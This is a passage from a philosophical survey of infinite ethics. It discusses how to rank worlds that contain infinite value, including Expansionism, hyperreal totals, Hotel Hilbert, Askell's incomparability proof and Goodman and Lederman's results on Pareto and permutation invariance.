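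2sT²(s/v − 1),

which is negative. The table gives the totals for suffering that spreads at 1 metre a year, treating people as evenly spread along the line.

| Growth of the region (metres a year) | Total after 10 years | Total after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | −50 | −5,000 |

Every person in this world is happy for a finite time and then suffers forever, yet at every moment only finitely many people are suffering. A fast-growing region mostly includes people the suffering has not reached, while a slow-growing one mostly includes the later years of people it has reached, so the sign of the total depends on the speed. Askell points out that Expansionism allows both speeds and so gives no answer. Arntzenius accepts this because he thinks neither world need be better when the answer depends on the speed. The speed matters only if there is a first moment,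 because if everyone had also been happy throughout an infinite past, the region would include those years too, and the total would be positive at any speed.

Wilkinson's balls yield a ranking only because the distance formula treats some number of metres as equal to one year. The world is better than an empty one if that number is greater than v, and worse if it is smaller. Wilkinson grants that there are many ways to combine distance and duration into one measure.

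### Relativity and broken orders

In relativity, the speed of light provides a natural way to convert time into distance, but uniform expansion is harder to define. Observers who move relative to each other disagree about lengths and about which events are simultaneous, so a region that grows uniformly for one observer does not for another. They agree on the spacetime interval between events, but this interval is zero for any two events on the same light ray, however far apart they are. A region containing everything within a fixed interval of some event therefore extends to infinity and could contain infinite value. Lauwers and Vallentyne assume Newtonian time for simplicity. Lee notes that one could use either observer-dependent regions of space or observer-independent regions of spacetime, and leaves the choice open.

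Some orders also contain gaps that no bounded region can cross. Bostrom describes a pair of worlds whose locations have both a first and a last member, with infinitely many in between:

(2, 2, 2, 2, … …, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1, … …, 1, 2, 1, 1).

Counting forwards from the first location never reaches the right-hand part, and counting backwards from the last never reaches the left-hand part. The first world is better by 1 at infinitely many locations and worse by 1 at only one. Yet SBI2 does not rank the worlds, because a bounded region that starts at the location where the first world is worse can never grow to include any of the gains. Differential Betterness ranks the first world higher, since the gains are infinite and the losses finite. So a theorist who adopts SBI2 still needs Differential Betterness, which does not depend on order.

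### Exact sizes for infinite totals

SBI2 and both forms of Expansionism only rank worlds, which is not enough for choosing between gambles. Lauwers and Vallentyne's limits are numbers, but they are plus infinity for every infinitely good world. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord tries to tell such worlds apart with the hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers to include infinite and infinitely small numbers. Each hyperreal is represented by a sequence of real numbers, and Ord represents an infinite sum by the sequence of its partial sums. The partial sums of 1 + 1 + 1 + … are 1, 2, 3, …, and this sequence represents an infinite number called ω. In the same way, 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω, and 0 + 1 + 1 + … equals ω − 1. These numbers combine with probabilities as finite ones do. A 60% chance of (2, 2, 2, …), and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 1.2ω, which is more than the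 ω from getting (1, 1, 1, …) for certain.

Two sequences represent the same number if they agree at a "large" set of positions. A rule called an ultrafilter specifies which sets are large. Every set that leaves out only finitely many positions is large, and for any other set, either that set or the set of remaining positions is large, but not both. Some sums depend on which ultrafilter is used. The partial sums of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … are 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on, so the total is ω/2 + 1/2 if the odd positions are large and −ω/2 if the even ones are. Ord prefers to assert only what holds for every ultrafilter. This ranks streams exactly as overtaking does, but the hyperreals also give the size of the differences. The immortal with days (3, 2, 3, 2, …) is better off than the one with (4, 0, 4, 0, …) by either ω/2 or ω/2 − 3/2, depending on the ultrafilter.

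Totals under this method still depend on the order. The alternating harmonic series has a total infinitely close to ln 2 (about 0.693) in the usual order, and infinitely close to (ln 2)/2 (about 0.347) with two negative terms after each positive one. Unlike ordinary sums, hyperreal sums depend on the order even when no value is negative. For example, (1, 0, 1, 0, …) has a hyperreal total of about ω/2, and listing the same values as (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, …) raises it to about 2ω/3. Ord applies the method to times, which come in an order, and does not see how to apply it to a set of people.

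For space, Ord adds up the value inside a cube or sphere that grows around an origin. If every unit of volume contains an amount of value ρ, a sphere gives (4/3)πρω³ and a cube gives 8ρω³. Dividing each by the volume of the same shape with a radius of 1 gives ρω³ in both cases, so the result doesn't depend on the shape. It still depends on the origin. In the world with a good of 1 at every metre to the right and a bad of −1 at every metre to the left, moving the origin c metres to the right makes the total exactly 2c. Ord acknowledges that physical space seems to have no privileged origin, and that the method would need substantial further development to apply to a realistic universe.

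## Whether the arrangement of people in space and time should matter

Many additive theories locate value in people, experiences or lives, and Bostrom doubts that such theories can justifiably rank worlds using the order of times and places. Everyone lives at some time and place, but classical utilitarians hold that facts such as where a person was born have no moral importance in themselves.

Bostrom's example is Hotel Hilbert, which has infinitely many numbered rooms with one guest in each. Every guest has a value of either 1 or 0. The argument has four steps, which cannot all be true:

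1. SBI2, applied to the rooms in order, ranks (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, …) above (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, …), because every run of three or more rooms contains more value in the first arrangement.
2. The guests can get from the first arrangement to the second by changing rooms.
3. Every guest keeps the same welfare throughout.
4. A world becomes better or worse only if someone in it becomes better or worse off.

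In step 2, the guests with a value of 1 move, in their existing order, to rooms 1, 4, 7, 10 and so on. The guests with a value of 0 move to rooms 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9 and so on. Every guest has a room, and every room is occupied.

Bostrom suggests that proponents of some additive theories might reject step 4, as a fairly small concession to the strangeness of infinity. They could still hold that nobody has higher moral status than anyone else, that it doesn't matter who is who, and that the value of a finite world is the sum of the values of its parts. Rearranging people would matter morally only if infinitely many of them moved.

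Bostrom's alternative is to fall back on SBI1, which uses no order. If the rooms are the locations, SBI1 also ranks the first arrangement higher in this example, because every room has at least as much value in it as in the second. To avoid this conclusion, one has to count value by guest instead of by room. The order makes a difference if the second arrangement is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, …) instead. The room-by-room differences then repeat 1, 1, −1, so SBI1 does not rank the two arrangements, while SBI2 still ranks the first higher. The guests could again get from one arrangement to the other by changing rooms.

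### Shuffling one world or both

The guests in Hotel Hilbert keep their own welfare when they move. Full anonymity goes further and allows people to exchange welfare levels. An example from Luc Van Liedekerke shows that it conflicts with Pareto. Suppose the people in one world have welfare levels (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) and the same people in another have (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …). The second person is better off in the second world and nobody is worse off, so by Pareto the second world is better. But both worlds contain infinitely many ones and zeros, so a shuffle turns either list into the other, and by full anonymity the worlds are equally good.

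Hamkins and Montero give up the Pareto principle. They imagine a soccer team with infinitely many players, whose talent levels are …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, … and are printed on their shirts. Players with negative levels harm the team, for instance by scoring own goals. Training then raises everyone's level by 1. The team needs no new shirts, because each player can give their old one to the player who used to be one level below. Hamkins and Montero conclude that the team is no better than before.

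Lauwers and Vallentyne reply that the answer depends on what the locations are, and that for a soccer team these are more plausibly positions on the field than individual players. If each player takes over the position of the player who used to be one level better, every position has the same talent as before, and the team has not improved. If the players stay where they are, every position gains 1, and Lauwers and Vallentyne use Zero Independence to argue that the team is better. Askell adds that anyone who wanted to be talented would choose the trained team, whichever player they would be. This reply seems stronger for welfare than for soccer, since a gain in welfare is good for the person who gets it whatever happens to the overall pattern.

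Permutation Invariance is compatible with Pareto because it applies the same shuffle to both worlds. If one world is better for someone and worse for nobody, this remains true after the same people exchange places in both worlds. In *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, Goodman and Lederman (2024) prefer this condition as a definition of impartiality. They point out that a ranking based on Pareto alone violates full anonymity even though it gives nobody special treatment.

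Permutation Invariance still excludes the overtaking and catching-up criteria when the locations are people. Under either criterion, a world of ones and minus ones can change from better to worse than a world of zeros when its values are rearranged, even though the same rearrangement leaves the world of zeros unchanged. A principle that covered only rearrangements of finitely many people would not exclude these criteria, because such rearrangements never change their rankings.

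### Balmy and Blustery

Askell's main objection to Expansionism is that it conflicts with Pareto. The worlds Balmy and Blustery are laid out like Clement and Stormy, the two endless seas of four-person islands, but Balmy and Blustery contain the same people as each other. These people belong to three infinite groups, X, Y and Z.

| World | Odd-numbered islands | Even-numbered islands |
|---|---|---|
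| Balmy | Three from X (happy), one from Y (miserable) | Three from X (happy), one from Z (miserable) |
| Blustery | Three from Z (miserable), one from X (happy) | Three from Z (miserable), one from Y (happy) |

Three in four people are happy on every island of Balmy, but only one in four on every island of Blustery, so Expansionism ranks Balmy higher. Pareto ranks Blustery higher, because group X is happy in both worlds, group Z is miserable in both, and group Y is happy only in Blustery. This is possible because the groups are infinite, so X can fill three of the four places on every island in Balmy but only one place on every second island in Blustery.

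Askell considers this a refutation, arguing that ethics is about how well people's lives go and not about the pattern of welfare across space and time. Arntzenius, whose version of Expansionism Askell adapts, expects most people to agree. He has no strong view himself and would prefer to call such cases indeterminate.

A defender of Expansionism could apply it only to worlds with different populations, which Pareto does not compare. Clement and Stormy are worlds of this kind, and Askell proves that ranking them leads to a contradiction too.

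### Why Clement and Stormy are incomparable

The proof uses four axioms. Two are Pareto and Transitivity. The others concern a person's role in a world, which includes where they live and how happy they are:

- **Qualitativeness:** if two pairs of worlds are alike in every respect except which particular people have which roles, the ranking is the same in both pairs.
- **The Permutation Principle:** for any pair of worlds and any way of reassigning the roles in it, some pair of worlds has the roles assigned in that way.

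Together these extend Permutation Invariance to everything about a world, including its layout. Expansionism satisfies Qualitativeness, because swapping the people doesn't change the pattern of happiness across the islands.

Suppose that Clement is at least as good as Stormy. Divide Clement's people into infinite groups A, B and C, and Stormy's people, none of whom live in Clement, into D, E and F. By the Permutation Principle, there is a duplicate pair of worlds in which Stormy's people live in Duplicate Clement and Clement's people live in Duplicate Stormy. One can choose the roles so that the groups fare as follows.

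| World | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clement | Happy | Miserable | Miserable | – | – | – |
| Stormy | – | – | – | Happy | Happy | Miserable |
| Duplicate Clement | – | – | – | Happy | Miserable | Miserable |
| Duplicate Stormy | Happy | Happy | Miserable | – | – | – |

1. Clement is at least as good as Stormy, by assumption.
2. Stormy is better than Duplicate Clement, by Pareto, because the people in E are better off and nobody is worse off.
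3. Duplicate Clement is at least as good as Duplicate Stormy, by Qualitativeness and the assumption.
4. Duplicate Stormy is better than Clement, by Pareto, because the people in B are better off and nobody is worse off.

By Transitivity, Clement is then better than itself, which is impossible. So Clement is not at least as good as Stormy.

Now suppose instead that Stormy is at least as good as Clement, and take a different pair of duplicates. In the new Duplicate Stormy, some of the people who are happy in Clement are miserable, and no one is better off than in Clement. In the new Duplicate Clement, some of the people who are miserable in Stormy are happy, and no one is worse off than in Stormy. Clement is then better than the new Duplicate Stormy, which is at least as good as the new Duplicate Clement, which is better than Stormy. This makes Clement better than Stormy, which contradicts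 the supposition, so Stormy is not at least as good as Clement either.

The proof does not depend on the proportions of happy and miserable people, only on each world having infinitely many of both. It would also work if 999,999 people in every million were happy in one world and only one in every million were happy in the other. Askell proves similar results for worlds that share some or all of their people.

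### Which axiom to give up

Ranking Clement above Stormy requires rejecting one of the four axioms. A few philosophers reject Transitivity, but it is hard to choose the best of several worlds if the ranking is circular. If we reject Qualitativeness, a complete qualitative description of two worlds might not settle which is better. It might also matter, say, whether the president was Barack Obama or someone exactly like him in every respect. Askell thinks this cannot make a moral difference.

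If people have their parents essentially, as many philosophers think, then some of the role reassignments covered by the Permutation Principle describe impossible worlds, such as one in which Bill Clinton is the father of his own father. Askell replies that the ranking should extend to any world one can describe without a logical contradiction, even if it is metaphysically impossible. Otherwise two worlds might be comparable merely because some of their inhabitants were related, which seems morally irrelevant. Someone who thinks impossible worlds have no place in a ranking will not accept this reply. But the proof about Clement and Stormy only requires people who could have lived on different islands and been happier or less happy, so it does not obviously fail if parentage is essential.

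Critics most often target the Pareto principle. Van Liedekerke and Luc Lauwers suggest limiting it to gains for infinitely many people, and compare the full principle to a demand that we see every face in an infinite crowd. Askell objects that this limit would ignore very large benefits to any finite number of people. The limit also would not help with Clement and Stormy, because both uses of Pareto in the proof involve gains for an infinite group.

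Pareto for people conflicts with Pareto for positions in space and time, and Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation*, rejects the first in favour of the second. Wilkinson has some sympathy with Askell's view that people matter and patterns do not, but argues that it leaves the outcomes of too many realistic choices unranked. For Wilkinson, a ranking may leave out exotic cases, but it must cover the outcomes of every choice that someone will actually face.

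Ordinary acts seem to produce the kind of worlds Askell's proof covers. Helping someone cross a street can change who is born later, so two possible futures may eventually have nobody in common. If each contains infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones, Askell's axioms leave them unranked. But Wilkinson's own rule also fails to rank helping against not helping, so the need to guide everyday choices does not clearly favour ranking by position over ranking by people. Ranking by position does have the advantage in regular cases such as Clement and Stormy.

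Askell accepts widespread incomparability because giving up any of the four axioms seems worse, but acknowledges that this position is uncomfortable. No satisfactory theory yet explains how to choose between acts with incomparable outcomes, and Askell argues that this problem also affects theories in which consequences are not the only thing that matters.

### The person born at a given time

*Infinite utility* proposes a compromise that treats "people at times" as the basic locations. Each location is defined as whoever is born at a certain time, just as "the winner of the 2040 election" means whoever wins it.

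This avoids a standard objection to treating times as the locations. In a world called Ordeal, one person is born in each period and lives for two periods. The first person has a value of −2 in their first period and 4 in their second, the next has −8 and 16, the third has −32 and 64, and so on. Everyone's life is good overall, with totals of 2, 8, 32 and so on. But each person's good period coincides with the next person's bad one, which outweighs it, so the totals for the periods are −2, −4, −16, −64 and so on. Counting by times therefore ranks Ordeal below a world where everyone has 0, while counting by people at times ranks it above that world.

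The proposal also ranks some futures with different people. Suppose that conserving a resource gives the person born in each period a value of 2, while depleting it gives 3 to those born in the first two periods and 1 to everyone later. If different people are born under each policy, Pareto for people does not rank the policies. But if we compare the people born in the same period under each policy, conservation has infinite total gains and a total loss of 2, so Differential Betterness ranks it higher.

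The justification comes from Derek Parfit's No Difference View. On this view, if we think a choice affects the same people either way and then discover that it changes who will exist, the discovery should not affect our moral reasoning. People identified by when they are born also have an order by definition, although particular people do not. The person born in 1950 might have been born later, but "whoever is born in 1950" cannot refer to someone born in 1960. *Infinite utility* therefore allows rules that add up value in order of birth.

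The proposal conflicts with Pareto for people when the same individuals can be born in a different order. Askell imagines a freezer with infinitely many embryos, one brought to life in each period. Living conditions alternate between poor, with a value of 1, and good, with a value of 2. Using the embryos in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, … gives embryo 1 a poor life. The order 3, 1, 5, 2, 7, 4, 9, 6, … gives embryo 1 a good life and leaves the lives of all the others as good as before. By Pareto the second order is better, but *Infinite utility* counts the two as equally good because the conditions in each period are the same.

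*Infinite utility* argues that this is awkward for those who put people first, since they usually object to rules that depend on order. They can answer that order matters here only because it determines who gets which life, and embryo 1 does benefit. The theory also assumes one birth per period at fixed times, so it would need a looser definition of a person at a time if births came a second earlier in one future or if two people were born at once.

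### How much an order-free ranking can say

Goodman and Lederman ask how many worlds can be compared if the locations are people and their order doesn't matter. They first prove that some pairs must remain unranked. Let A and B be infinite groups with no members in common. In world W, everyone in A has value 1 and everyone else has 0. In world V, everyone in B has value 1 and everyone else has 0. Swapping the two groups turns each world into the other, so by Permutation Invariance neither can be better.

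W and V cannot be equally good either. Lowering one member of A to 0 gives a slightly worse world, W⁻. If W and V were equally good, V would be better than W⁻. But exchanging B with the people who still have 1 in W⁻ turns V into W⁻ and W⁻ into V, so W⁻ would also be better than V.

To find out how much one can rank, Goodman and Lederman add an axiom called Quasi-Independence. Under this axiom, if world W is at least as good as world V, then W mixed with any third world is at least as good as V mixed with that same world in the same proportions. In a half-and-half mixture, for example, each person's welfare is the average of their welfare in the two worlds.

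The new axiom rules out the view that large gains should outweigh small losses when there are infinitely many of both. Suppose everyone has 1 in V, while in W infinitely many people have 3 and infinitely many have 0. If the population is divided into four infinite groups, W can be shuffled in four ways, each giving 3 to a different group and 0 to the other three. If W were at least as good as V, each shuffled version would be too, because shuffling does not affect V. By Quasi-Independence, the average of the four versions would also be at least as good as V. But everyone has 3/4 in that average, so it is worse than V by Pareto.

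If V were at least as good as W, it would also have to be at least as good as the average of versions of W that give 3 to three of the groups and 0 to the fourth, which gives everyone 9/4. So neither world is at least as good as the other.

Goodman and Lederman prove that, among worlds with finitely many different welfare levels, Differential Betterness and Differential Indifference give the largest ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto, Permutation Invariance and Quasi-Independence. Any other ranking that satisfies the three axioms contains only comparisons that this one also contains. So anyone who accepts the axioms cannot rank two such worlds when the gains and losses between them are both infinite.

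This is a better argument for leaving such worlds unranked than the one from Restricted Transfers. Goodman and Lederman show that Restricted Transfers is inconsistent with Lauwers and Vallentyne's ranking. Suppose half of an infinite population has 2 and the other half has −2. By Pareto, this world is better than one where the first half has 1 and the second half still has −2. Transfers can turn the better world into one where everyone has 0, so the world of zeros should also be better than the worse world, but Lauwers and Vallentyne's ranking leaves those two incomparable. The original proof works if the principle covers only comparisons with a world of zeros, but Goodman and Lederman see little independent reason to accept that weaker version.

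The theorem does not extend to worlds with infinitely many welfare levels. Suppose infinitely many people gain 1 while others lose 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The total loss is infinite, so Differential Betterness does not rank the two outcomes. But Goodman and Lederman construct a larger ranking that satisfies all three axioms and ranks the change as an improvement, because infinitely many gains exceed some fixed size and only finitely many losses do. Even the larger ranking cannot compare the population with values 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4, … with a world of zeros, since only finitely many of its gains exceed any fixed size. Whether a largest ranking exists for such worlds is an open question.

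Quasi-Independence also has opponents, including egalitarians. One derivation of it, by Goodman and Lederman, assumes that two gambles are equally good if they give each person the same expected welfare. Principles of this kind need care in infinite worlds. Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, explore a conflict between the principle that what is better for everyone is better overall and the principle that what is sure to turn out better is better. Wilkinson's energy source is an example of this conflict, because it improves everyone's prospects but is certain to make the world worse. However, Goodman and Lederman's derivation uses only gambles with finitely many possible outcomes, while the energy source has infinitely many.

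### Complete rankings that nobody can describe

Using times instead of people does not guarantee a complete ranking that anyone could apply. Economists have studied endless sequences of generations, where the order is not in dispute. They have usually required Pareto for generations and finite anonymity, which says that exchanging values among finitely many generations makes a sequence neither better nor worse. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings meeting these requirements exist, but William Zame in 2007 and Lauwers in 2010 independently proved that no one can explicitly describe one. The existence proofs rely on the axiom of choice or something like it, which guarantees that a ranking exists without giving a rule for comparing two given sequences.

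Zame also showed that if a strict ranking satisfies finite anonymity, a pair of sequences chosen at random has probability 1 of being unranked. Wilkinson therefore asks only for a ranking that covers the choices people actually face.

Askell's result for people is stronger in one respect, because its four axioms rule out any complete ranking of worlds, even one that nobody could describe. A complete ranking of generations does exist, although nobody can write it down.
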